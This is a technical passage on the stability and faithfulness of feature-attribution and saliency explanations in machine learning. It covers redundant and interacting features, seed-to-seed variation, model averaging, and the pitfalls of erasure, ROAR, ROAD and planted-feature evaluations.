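When most features are noise and training data are scarce, a limit can even raise accuracy. Suppose one column out of 50 determines a numerical answer, apart from random noise with variance σ², and the other 49 are irrelevant. If the columns follow independent normal distributions, a linear model that uses p columns, including the relevant one, and learns from n rows by least squares has an expected squared error on new data of

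σ² × (1 + p / (n − p − 1))

The table gives this error as a multiple of σ²:

| Training rows | All 50 columns | Relevant column only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.020 | 1.010 |
| 1,000 | 1.053 | 1.001 |
| 10,000 | 1.005 | 1.000 |

With 100 rows, the irrelevant columns double the error because the model uses them to fit noise in the training data. With 10,000 rows, they barely increase it. The health data of Erion and colleagues, which have more columns than training patients, are closest to the 100-row case.

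The limit helps only if training picks the right column, and small datasets make that difficult too. Suppose one yes-or-no column matches the correct answer 60 per cent of the time, and 49 others match it half the time, by chance. In 20 training rows, the useful column has a 13 per cent chance of matching at least 15 times, while the chance that at least one of the 49 useless columns does is 64 per cent. A model that keeps only the best-looking column will often keep a useless one, and a faithful explanation will highlight that column.

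### Redundant signals

Suppose two genes are always active together, so their columns are identical. A model with output a·x₁ + b·x₂ makes the same predictions for every pair of weights with the same sum. If the weights must add up to 1, every way of dividing the weight between the two genes gives the same accuracy.

The penalty may not determine which gene is chosen either. An L1 penalty is 1 for every split into nonnegative weights, so it favors none of them. An entropy penalty is highest at (0.5, 0.5) and has two equal minima of zero, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its slope with respect to a, the weight on the first gene, is −ln(a / (1 − a)), so gradient descent moves away from the middle. All the weight ends up on the first gene if a starts at 0.51, and on the second if it starts at 0.49. The choice of gene therefore depends on the random seed that sets the starting weights.

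Either model's explanation can be perfectly faithful. If the model ended at (1, 0), changing the second gene's value doesn't affect its output, so a score of zero for that gene is correct. But a biologist would be wrong to conclude that the second gene has nothing to do with the disease, because another seed would have produced an equally accurate model with the opposite explanation.

A model can drop one of two identical columns without losing accuracy, but real substitutes are rarely identical. If two instruments measure the same quantity with independent errors of equal size, averaging their readings halves the error variance. A model that uses only one instrument loses that improvement, and it fails completely if that instrument breaks.

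Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, turn the problem into a short proof. They ask for three properties in a ranking of features:

- it is faithful, so a feature ranks above another whenever the model gives it a higher score
- it is stable, so the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce
- it is complete, so it puts every pair of features in order

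If two possible models score the genes in opposite orders, no ranking can have all three properties. A complete and stable ranking puts the same gene first for both models, which contradicts one model's scores. The proof is sound but depends entirely on such models existing. Random training on interchangeable features generally produces them, unless training always divides the weight equally among the features.

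The theorem also applies to models without feature competition, since weights of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) already reverse the ranking. The map hardly changes between those two models. Competition makes the reversal much more serious because the weights can change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which moves all the weight to the other gene.

Caraker and colleagues measured reversals in feature rankings with SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features. They report that retraining boosted trees with a different random seed produced unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. On a breast-cancer dataset, correlated features changed places in up to 48 per cent of comparisons, close to the 50 per cent expected from chance. They give the example of a lender that must tell rejected applicants the main reason for the decision. If income and debt-to-income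 ratio are strongly correlated, the stated reason can depend on the seed.

Boosted trees can also favour one feature over its substitutes without any penalty. Each tree corrects the errors of the previous ones, so the first feature that training selects uses up the signal it shares with its substitutes. Caraker and colleagues derive that the model should use this feature 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as often as a substitute, where ρ is their correlation. At ρ = 0.9 this idealised formula gives 5.26, but the measured ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. They expect the ratio to approach 1 as the number of trees grows in a random forest, where every tree learns independently.

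Their claim that L1-penalised regression (the Lasso) keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group is too strong. If two features are correlated at 0.5 and matter equally, the Lasso's solution on unlimited data is unique and symmetrical, so it keeps both or neither. The indifference described above arises only when the features are identical, or nearly identical in a small sample.

### Interacting signals

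In an exclusive-or, the answer is 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1. The two features together determine the answer, but if all four combinations are equally common, either feature alone predicts it no better than guessing. Limiting a model to one feature therefore reduces its accuracy from 100 to 50 per cent.

Even when the limit allows two features, neither can win a place by itself. Take a hard selector that keeps the columns with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and pays λ for each one it keeps. Assume that its predictor already makes the best prediction possible from whatever it receives. The prediction loss is then zero with both columns and ln 2, or 0.693, otherwise, so the expected cost is

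0.693 × (1 − p₁p₂) + λ(p₁ + p₂)

The slope with respect to p₁ is λ − 0.693p₂. Training therefore raises the first column's probability only if the second column's is already above λ / 0.693, which is 0.14 for λ = 0.1. If both probabilities start at 0.5, they rise to 1 and the final cost is 0.2. If both start at 0.1, they fall to 0 and the cost stays at 0.693. The two runs differ only in their starting probabilities, so a selector that starts with most features switched off can miss a combination that it would find if it started with more of them switched on.

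A single score per feature also describes such a model badly. When the first column is 1 and the second is 0, the output is 1. Leave-one-out removes a feature by setting it to 0. Removing the first column lowers the output to 0, but the second column is already 0, so removing it changes nothing and its score is zero. Yet setting the second column to 1 would also have lowered the output to 0.

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested saliency methods on artificial datasets built from such logical rules, so they could work out which inputs were relevant. They distinguish between the smallest sets of inputs that are enough to derive the answer and the largest set of inputs that carry any relevant information. For the rule "at least one column is 1" and the input (1, 1), either column alone is a smallest sufficient set, while the largest relevant set contains both.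 A concentrated map can highlight just one of these columns when the reader wants to see every relevant input.

None of the methods Schwenke and Atzmueller tested captured all the necessary information in every scenario. They argue for adding scores for pairs of inputs, which helped distinguish logical relations. But the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of inputs. A 784-pixel image has 306,936 pairs, so scoring them loses much of the brevity that competition was supposed to bring.

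### A theorem about sparse learning algorithms

The redundant case underlies the no-free-lunch theorem in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012), which shows that a learning algorithm can't be both sparse and uniformly stable.

Uniform stability with bound β means that removing one training example and retraining never changes the model's loss on an input by more than β. This is a worst-case guarantee, so it must hold for every dataset, removed example and input. A useful bound shrinks as the dataset grows, because removing one example from a million should barely change the loss.

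Duplicate features can make a sparse model's predictions unstable. Suppose nearly every training row has the values (1, 1) and the answer 1, but one odd row has the values (0, 1) and the answer 0. Training with an L1 penalty gives a model that uses only the first column, because using the second would give a wrong answer on the odd row. If that row is removed, the two columns are identical, and a model that uses only the second is equally good. The prediction for the odd row can therefore jump from 0 to almost 1. A penalty on the sum of squared weights divides the weight between the columns, so removing the row changes the prediction much less.

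The next table shows the change in the prediction for the odd row when each penalty has a strength of 0.01 and the loss is the average squared error:

| Ordinary rows | L1 penalty, worst case | Sum-of-squares penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Almost 1 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | Almost 1 | 0.0025 |

More data makes the second penalty more stable, but not the first. The argument depends only on at least one optimal solution using one copy of a duplicated feature and ignoring the other, which is a reasonable minimum to expect of a sparse method.

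Wibisono, Rosasco and Poggio (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Uniform Stability of Regularization Algorithms*, explain the second column. They proved that a penalty gives uniform stability if it is strongly convex on bounded domains, meaning that it curves upwards at least as much as some parabola. The sum of squares has this property. L1 doesn't, but adding a small sum-of-squares term gives it the property. The combined penalty can still set the weights of useless features to zero, but it gives identical features equal weights, so it no longer removes duplicates.

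The theorem applies less to deep networks than its title suggests. Uniform stability is defined over the worst possible dataset, while an ordinary dataset may contain no near-duplicate features. It also measures how much the loss changes when a training example is removed, rather than how much the map changes with the random seed. In the two-gene case, the explanation changes although the predictions on ordinary data never do. A deep network's training loss also usually has many low points even without a sparsity penalty, so training may not be uniformly stable to begin with.

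The theorem also does not imply that sparse models predict badly. Uniform stability is one way to guarantee that a model will do well on new data, but a sparse model can do well without it. The mechanism behind the theorem carries over to deep networks. If several features are equally useful for a prediction and training rewards using only one, small chance differences can determine which one the network uses.

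### How much explanations vary between training runs

Ordinary networks already vary a great deal between training runs. For *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNette, varying only the random choices. Validation accuracy ranged from 87.4 to 89.1 per cent. For each image, they averaged the 30 networks' saliency maps and computed the standard deviation of each pixel's score. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the length of the average map, treated as a vector, divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. A ratio below 1 means that the part of the map that changes between networks is larger than the part that stays the same.

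When the ratio is s, the cosine between two networks' maps is typically about s² / (1 + s²). A cosine of 1 means the maps are identical except for brightness. The last column gives the cosine from this formula.

| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Approximate cosine between two networks |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Gradients | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.32 |
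| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, middle layer | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.36 | 0.85 |

DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, and SmoothGrad averages saliency maps over noisy copies of the image. Both are designed to improve on plain gradients, but neither reduces the variation between networks much.

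Grad-CAM has an advantage in this comparison because it usually discards negative scores. Even random scores between 0 and 1 would have a ratio of 1.73, since their average is well above zero. The middle-layer result is therefore less impressive than it looks. Only the last-layer maps exceed 1.73, and they are too coarse to show which of two neighbouring pixels affects a network's prediction more.

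Woerl and colleagues also found that gradients were more stable in wider networks and less stable in deeper or more nonlinear ones. When they gave all the networks the same starting weights and varied only the remaining random choices, the ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83, so the starting weights account for only part of the variation.

They caution that the variation doesn't make the maps wrong. SHAP may vary most because it responds closely to the particular features each network uses, in which case its instability would result from its faithfulness.

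Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated the sources of randomness more fully. The Rashomon effect is the existence of many equally accurate models that work differently. For each of five datasets, they trained pools of 100 networks, varying the starting weights, the order of the training data, the dropout pattern, or all three. They then compared the top 5 to 25 per cent of features between networks that were almost equally accurate and gave the same prediction for the same input.

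On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally produced the least overlap between explanations. The sources of variation differed less on images. Having more near-best models did not necessarily mean their explanations agreed less, so counting the runs that reach nearly the same accuracy does not show how much their maps agree. Apicella and colleagues treat low overlap as evidence that the networks use different features, but not as proof that they work differently inside.

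These experiments used ordinary networks, and selecting a short list of features can make the variation more visible. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradient scores to select feature subsets from coral data with only thirteen samples. It measured how stable the subsets were across seeds, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means identical subsets. The gradient-based subsets scored between 0.00 and 0.06. Selecting features with a t-test, which compares the averages of two groups, gave identical subsets each time and scored 1.00.

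A t-test involves no random seed and always gives the same result on the same data, so its perfect score is less informative than it seems. The near-zero score is more informative, although thirteen samples are too few to expect much from a neural network.

Coarser explanations vary less between training runs. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examined networks that plan delivery routes, retraining each design with four seeds. The networks agreed on the most important location only about half the time, but they agreed on the most important family of features 63 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the design. Some of that agreement may be chance, since there are fewer families than locations. Agreement was lowest in designs that spread their decisions over many features, which suggests that concentration can sometimes help stability when one family clearly dominates.

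### Varying the strength of competition

Most papers compare a method at one setting with an ordinary network, which shows one point on the curve between accuracy and concentration. Varying the strength shows whether a small amount of competition is cheap and where the cost starts to rise. The worked cases lead to very different curves. The next table gives the best possible accuracy in per cent, assuming that training selects the right columns and has enough data:

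| Columns kept | 25 independent signals | 25 copies of one signal | Exclusive-or of two columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| 5 | 68 | 60 | 100 |
| 25 | 85 | 60 | 100 |

A flat curve thus means that the model can do without the extra columns, not that they are uninformative. In the second case all 25 columns are equally informative, but the curve doesn't show that the choice among them was arbitrary.

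Published results cover only parts of such curves. For gradient maps, the 2026 experiments of Lunk and colleagues come closest to a full curve. Performance fell little at the smallest attacks and more at larger ones. When Si and colleagues raised the reward in InterpreTabNet in 2024, the masks grew sparser and accuracy fell. They checked the masks' reliability by comparing subgroups of the data, which doesn't show whether training with another random seed would select the same columns.

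A sweep over competition strengths also has to allow for random variation in accuracy. In the 2026 study by Apicella and colleagues, the accuracy of networks that recognise spoken letters had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points across training runs. Two runs with the same settings therefore typically differ by about 2.4 points, which is more than many of the accuracy losses reported for competition. Reducing the standard error of a comparison between two strengths to half a point would take about 23 runs at each strength. On small photographs the standard deviation was only 0.3 to 0.5 points, so far fewer runs would be enough.

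Someone then has to choose a point on the curve. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, used the strongest penalty whose F1 score on validation data stayed within three points of the ordinary model's. They applied this rule to conicity and tying, the two penalties that separate hidden states, and measured whether different saliency methods agreed about the same model. The table gives the average correlation for a BiLSTM:

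| Data | Ordinary | Conicity penalty | Tying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| SST | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Types of question | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| IMDb | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Agreement rose in seven of the eight comparisons and fell in the other, which tested the conicity penalty on IMDb. These results can't be carried over directly, because the penalties don't make features compete and agreement between methods is different from stability across seeds. The selection rule can be carried over, but it may allow a loss of almost three points when a slightly weaker penalty would have given nearly the same explanation with a loss of one point.

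### Averaging over models

The most direct way to reduce variation between seeds is to train several models and average their maps. If the random parts of the maps are independent, averaging n maps raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √n. For the gradients that Woerl and colleagues measured, averaging 30 networks' maps would raise the ratio from 0.59 to about 3.2.

However, averaging makes maps less concentrated. The average map of the two gene models gives both genes equal weight. The biologist can learn from it that both genes are informative, but it doesn't describe either model. If a hospital uses the first model, the average map wrongly gives the second gene half the credit for that model's decisions.

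One solution is to use all the models for prediction as well. The average of the models' gradients is the gradient of their average output, so the averaged map is then a correct gradient map of the combined model. But the hospital has to run every model for each patient, and the combined model depends on more features than any of its members. Caraker and colleagues instead leave the deployed model unchanged and average the absolute SHAP scores of separately trained copies. They correctly present the result as an explanation of what models of this kind learn, but it can't replace an explanation of an individual decision by the deployed model.

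The number of models needed depends on how close the features are. If Δ is the true average difference between two features' scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across seeds, Caraker and colleagues recommend at least

2.71 × σ² / Δ²

models. When σ is twice Δ, that is 11 models. For normally distributed noise, the average then puts the two features in the wrong order about 5 per cent of the time. For truly interchangeable features Δ is zero and no number is enough, so the honest result is a tie.

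Averaging over more seeds doesn't remove the influence of the model's design either. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that models with matching predictions can differ in which features matter, and emphasizes differences between model classes. The average explanation over 30 networks of one design can therefore be very stable and still differ from the average for another design.

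### Selecting groups of features

Giving a group of features a single score avoids choosing arbitrarily among them. Both gene models assign a total of 1 to the pair, so the group's score is the same for every seed even though the two genes' scores are swapped between the models. However, the group score doesn't show which gene a particular model uses.

Image features can be grouped by region. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) pooled saliency scores over regions and used them to calculate correlations, to find the parts of an image that a network uses as a shortcut. The correlations were fairly stable across seeds in two network designs, although single maps can vary. A stable correlation is a weaker result than a stable map because it summarises many regions in one number.

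Groups also have to match the structure of the data. Suppose two features are independent with equal variance, and a third is their sum. The third has a correlation of 0.71 with each of the other two. Putting all three in one group hides that the first two carry different information, and leaving the third out hides that it can partly replace either.

*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (Zhang, Bien and Taeb, 2025) compares ways of handling highly correlated features in linear models. It starts from stability selection, which repeats a selection method on random parts of the data and ranks features by how often they are selected. Two near-identical features are each selected in about half the runs, so neither ranks highly, even if every run selects one of them. Counting how often any feature from a predefined cluster is selected solves this simple case.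 But in a dataset with more complicated correlations, clustering helped only partly and failed to identify the features that generated the answer.

### Reporting alternative subsets

Zhang, Bien and Taeb recommend reporting several short lists instead of one. If features 1 and 2 are substitutes, and so are 3 and 4, their method can return the lists (1, 3), (1, 4), (2, 3) and (2, 4), along with a note of which features can replace each other. The reader can then see that the choice between the lists is arbitrary.

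To find such lists, they compare sets of features by what they can predict, not by the features' names. For two centred features, the overlap is the square of their correlation. Selecting a feature that has a correlation of 0.95 with the right one therefore counts as 0.90 of a correct selection and 0.10 of a false one. In an ordinary count, it would be entirely false. This measure also keeps votes from being split between close substitutes, because a run that selects one gives nearly full support to the other.

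Ten pairs of substitutes produce 1,024 equally good lists, so with many pairs a table of substitutes is more useful than the lists themselves. Zhang, Bien and Taeb developed their method mainly for linear regression, where the set of possible predictions is easy to describe. A deep network can combine features in ways that this comparison misses. Features are also interchangeable only when someone trains a new model. A trained model that uses feature 1 doesn't start using feature 2 just because the two are correlated.

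*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes that every run use the same library of concepts, the same definition of a concept's absence, and the same rule that contributions add up, all fixed before training. This makes explanations from different runs easier to compare, but the contributions can still differ because the parameters do. The designer also has to choose the library in advance, and a feature missing from it can't appear in the explanation under its own name.

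## How measurements can mistake concentration for faithfulness

Retraining a model shows whether its explanation is stable, but a stable explanation can still be wrong. Researchers usually check for errors with localisation scores or erasure tests. A localisation score can rise without the map describing the network any better, and an erasure score can rise because the network has become less sensitive to missing pixels.

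### Better-placed maps on brain scans

In October 2026, Akter and colleagues tested whether better localisation improves faithfulness. They used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. Each slice showed one of three types of brain tumour, and radiologists had outlined the tumours. They trained a ResNet-50 with and without a loss called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), repeating this on five splits of the data that kept each patient's slices together.

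CGC compares two maps of each image. One is the Grad-CAM map of the original image, cropped and sometimes flipped. The other is the map that the network produces when the image itself has been cropped and flipped in the same way. The loss falls as these two maps become more alike, and as the first map becomes less like the maps of other images:

loss = −ln( exp(s_own / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ) )

Here s_own is the cosine similarity between the image's two maps, the sum covers every image in the batch including this one, and τ is 0.5. In a batch of three images, similarities of 0.9 with the image's own map and 0.5 with each of the other two maps give a loss of 0.64. If the two lower similarities fall to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.34.

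The loss targets consistency, not competition, because no pixel has to lose weight when another gains it. It does discourage flat maps, though. A flat map has a similarity of 1 with every other flat map, which in a batch of three gives a loss of 1.10. The table gives the averages and standard deviations over the five splits:

| Measure | Ordinary | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, % | 93.6 ± 1.9 | 94.9 ± 1.6 |
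| Highest-scoring pixel inside the tumour, % of slices | 27.2 ± 3.8 | 36.0 ± 4.0 |
| Saliency inside the tumour, % | 11.2 ± 1.6 | 18.0 ± 2.7 |
| Insertion (high is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion (low is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Removal of whole regions (high is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

Both localisation scores rose clearly, but the erasure tests gave conflicting results. Insertion and deletion scores both rose by 0.05, which is better for insertion but worse for deletion. The network with CGC therefore gave the target class a higher probability on altered images, whether the test was restoring pixels or removing them. A network that had only become more confident on damaged scans would produce the same result without a better map.

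The scores for each tumour type also seem to depend on how the network classifies damaged scans. For pituitary tumours, the ordinary network's maps put only 3.2 per cent of their saliency inside the tumour. Yet they had the best scores of the three types for deletion (0.07) and region removal (0.91), and the worst for insertion (0.43). Meningiomas had the best insertion score (0.96) and the worst deletion score (0.69). A network that tends to classify damaged scans as meningioma would produce this pattern with almost any map.

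Localisation is no substitute for measuring faithfulness on these data. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work that predicted the tumour type from parts of the scans outside the tumour, so a faithful map might well highlight those parts. The same caution applies to the localisation gains from class competition.

Akter and colleagues used one dataset, one network design, one explanation method and one random seed. They did not measure consistency, the property that CGC is meant to improve. Some training crops kept as little as 8 per cent of the image and may have cut out the tumour. Akter and colleagues conclude only that researchers should report localisation and faithfulness separately.

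### Comparing two trained models

When an erasure test compares two maps of one network, the same network processes all the altered images. Comparing an ordinary network with one trained to make its features compete is harder, because the test erases pixels in the order set by each network's own map, and the two networks react differently to missing pixels.

The second difference can be very large. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on complete photographs classified only 0.5 per cent of the altered ones correctly. The same design trained on altered photographs got 63.5 per cent right, not far below the 76.7 per cent it reaches on complete ones. No saliency map was involved, so the entire 63-point gap comes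 from familiarity with missing pixels.

Selectors and saliency-guided training both train the network on masked inputs, which can make it more tolerant of missing features and so raise its sufficiency and insertion scores. This tolerance can also lower its comprehensiveness score, since the network may stay confident after the top features are removed.

The scores an explanation can get also depend on the model. Suppose two features both equal 1, and a test removes them one at a time and averages the drop from the original output after each removal. If the model outputs 1 only when both features are present, the drops are 1 and 1 in either order, so the score is 1. If one feature is enough for the model to output 1, the drops are 0 and 1 in either order, and the score is 0.5. The first model's explanation looks twice as good, although ranking the features differently would not have changed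 either score.

*Normalized AOPC* (2024) demonstrates this problem with toy models and argues that it undermines comparisons between models in many influential studies. It proposes rescaling the score by the lowest and highest values possible for each model. Finding those limits takes a lot of computation, because even ten features can be removed in 3,628,800 orders. *EvalAttAI* (2023), which compares ordinary and adversarially trained networks, uses a correction that takes less computation, normalising each curve by the curve for a random ranking.

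### Ties among the zeros

Maps that score several features at exactly zero cause another problem, because a deletion test needs a complete ranking and those features are tied. Suppose a model has ten features, all equal to 1, and its output is 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.3xₖ, where xₖ is one of the other eight. If the map gives positive scores to x₁ and x₂ and zero to the rest, it misses xₖ, which also affects the output.

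After the test removes the first two features, the output is 0.3. If the test removes the missed feature next, the output drops to zero, and the average output over the ten removals is 0.09. If it removes the missed feature last, the average is 0.30. The same map can therefore score anywhere between 0.09 and 0.30 (lower is better), depending on how the program orders tied features. Many programs order them by position, so the score can depend on where a word appears in the sentence.

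Breaking the ties at random many times gives an average of 0.195, which at least doesn't favour any position. Stopping the test after the last nonzero feature avoids the ties, but both maps must then have the same number of features, or the longer list will have an advantage. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares image explanations at a fixed 10 and 20 per cent of the pixels, which works as long as each map has that many nonzero scores.

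None of these rank-based scores measures concentration. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) proposes a separate measure, the highest score divided by the average score. This ratio is rough, since it equals 2 both for weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 and for weights of 0.5, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, although the Gini index is 0.5 for the first set and 0.25 for the second.

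### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed Remove and Retrain (ROAR) to keep unfamiliar inputs from distorting the result. The tester computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network's accuracy is low, the removed pixels held information that the remaining pixels lacked.

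In the 2018 experiments, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared, which combines the squares of many noisy maps, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did much better. The procedure takes a lot of computation, since Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of method and share of removed pixels.

They supported the case for retraining with an artificial dataset of 16 columns, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the uninformative columns first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75 per cent of the columns were gone.

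However, all 16 columns also shared a strong source of noise, and a least-squares model can use the uninformative columns to cancel it. Given the formula for the columns, the original model would normally depend on the uninformative ones, so the test without retraining detected a real dependence. ROAR measures which features hold information about the label, but a particular model may depend on other features.

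This difference matters especially for models with feature competition. Suppose a selector keeps only one of two duplicate columns. ROAR removes that column, the retrained model uses the duplicate instead, and accuracy doesn't fall, so a correct explanation looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues therefore advise first masking the features that a model is known not to use, then retraining.

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape of the removed region. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. It classified CIFAR-10 images with almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for complete images. A map that outlines the object precisely can therefore score badly in ROAR, because the retrained network can still identify the class from the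 outline.

Their alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), is the test Bhusal and colleagues used. It hides the gap by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one a weight of 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

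Rong and colleagues compared the rankings of eight explanation methods when the most relevant pixels were removed first and when the least relevant were removed first. The rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01 with a fixed fill colour and 0.61 with ROAD's filling. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts the computing time to less than 1 per cent of ROAR's. But this agreement is between rankings of methods applied to the same kind of network. It doesn't show that filled-in pixels affect two differently trained networks equally, which would have to be true for the ROAD comparison by Bhusal and colleagues to be valid.

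ROAR and ROAD both give better scores to blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished maps without using the model or the image, so the blurring could not add information about the model. In the 2026 version of their paper, Gaussian blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its own maps brought their ROAR results level with those of methods that produce smoother maps.

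The cause is that neighbouring pixels can replace each other, so removing a whole block destroys more information than removing scattered pixels. Song and colleagues show this with two kinds of random removal on photographs of 200 bird species:

| Share removed | Accuracy after removing scattered pixels, % | Accuracy after removing one rectangle, % |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
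| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

Neither kind uses the model, yet one looks far better than the other. A technique that concentrates a map's weight in one compact patch could look better for the same reason, so a random control for such a map must match its shape as well as its size.

### Planting a feature that the model must use

All these tests lack a known right answer. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, create one by altering the dataset:

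1. Keep each example's label with probability r and flip it otherwise.
2. Plant a visible change, such as a watermark, according to the new label.
3. Train a model on the altered data.
4. Measure what share of the explanation falls on the places where the change can appear.

Without the planted feature, no model can be expected to exceed an accuracy of r or 1 − r, whichever is higher. At r = 0.5 the original image is useless for predicting the label, so a model that is right 95 per cent of the time must be using the planted feature. The calculation is the same as for localisation, but here we know that the marked region contains what the model uses.

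The region has to include every place where a change could appear. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a model can recognise a negative image by its empty top edge, so a map that highlights that edge is right.

In the 2021 tests on bird photographs, no saliency method came close to putting all its weight on the planted region. The best, SHAP, put 69 per cent there when the region covered an average of 40 per cent of the image. The maps generally detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

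Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A BiLSTM with softmax attention reached more than 97 per cent accuracy but gave the articles 8.6 per cent of its attention, only slightly more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words. Its hidden states may have carried information about the articles to other positions.

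Selectors did much better on the same reviews and chose the articles almost perfectly in all but one setting. The exception was when only the articles in one half of a review depended on the label. The selectors then also kept some uninformative articles from the other half, which the predictor received but didn't need. A short list can therefore still contain features that don't matter.

Label flipping makes it certain which feature a network uses. *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* planted a ball in every cat picture but left the labels unchanged, so its networks could use the cat, the ball or both. Removing the balls lowered one network's accuracy from 99 to 74 per cent, which confirms that it used them. In the networks trained with balls, the cat's share of saliency fell from 0.7–0.9 to 0.2–0.5, and much of the lost share moved to the ball. A localisation score based on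 the cat would have penalised the maps for this accurate change.

Planted features have limits too. They are usually simpler than natural ones, and a model may use only one corner of a watermark.

### Checking the direction of the effect

A map can also highlight an influential feature that counts against the prediction. Liu and colleagues test for this by removing the feature with the largest score, ignoring its sign. If the score was positive but the model becomes more confident after the removal, the explanation has failed for that input. It also fails if the score was negative and confidence drops. The table gives the share of failures in the 2022 tests, averaged over three ways of removing a feature:

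| Score | Yelp | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Liu and colleagues stress the importance of the gradient's sign, but multiplying by its size reduced failures at least as much. Multiplying by the size leaves every score positive, so it helps only by changing which feature ranks highest. Using both the sign and the size gave the best results.

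Sufficiency and comprehensiveness barely reflected these failures, because they average over as much as half of the input, so one wrong feature at the top has little effect. Sparse attention can't fix the problem by itself, since its weights are never negative either. If it puts all its weight on "dull" in a review that the model classifies as positive, the explanation is a single word that suggests the opposite class, with no other word to correct it.

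### A fair comparison

A convincing test of feature competition needs an ordinary model whose map is equally concentrated. If the competitive model's map has 13 nonzero words, the tester should cut the ordinary model's map to its top 13. If neither map has zeros, the tester can raise the ordinary model's scores to a power that makes the two maps' Gini indices match. Matching concentration matters most in planted-feature tests, which use the sizes of the scores, not just their order. Sharpening a map that already ranked the planted feature first would raise that feature's share of the total score, so the map would seem to improve.

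Each model also needs a random map with the same concentration and shape as a control. The map of another image would work, because it has a realistic shape but no connection to the image being tested. Objects tend to appear in the middle of photographs, so a map that always highlights the centre is a useful second control. *READ* (2026), which explains video classifiers, includes centre and random controls and reports concentration separately from faithfulness.

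Suppose two models give the following results when they receive only 10 per cent of the features:

| | Ordinary model, map cut to size | Model trained with competition |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with all features, % | 90 | 88 |
| Accuracy with the map's top features, % | 50 | 70 |
| Accuracy with a random map's features, % | 30 | 55 |
| Gain over the random map, points | 20 | 15 |
| Gain as a share of the largest possible gain, % | 33 | 45 |

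The competitive model scores 20 points higher in the second row, but it scores 25 points higher even with random features. Its map adds fewer points over random features than the ordinary map does, though it closes a larger share of the remaining gap. Results like these would leave open whether the competitive map is more faithful, and readers couldn't tell that from a paper that printed only one of the rows.

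Real results can also change direction depending on how the score is adjusted. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested image transformers after removing 70 or 90 per cent of their weights and retraining them. The insertion score's gain over a random map rose by 0.05 and 0.03 respectively, but the ratio of the insertion score to the model's confidence on the complete image fell.

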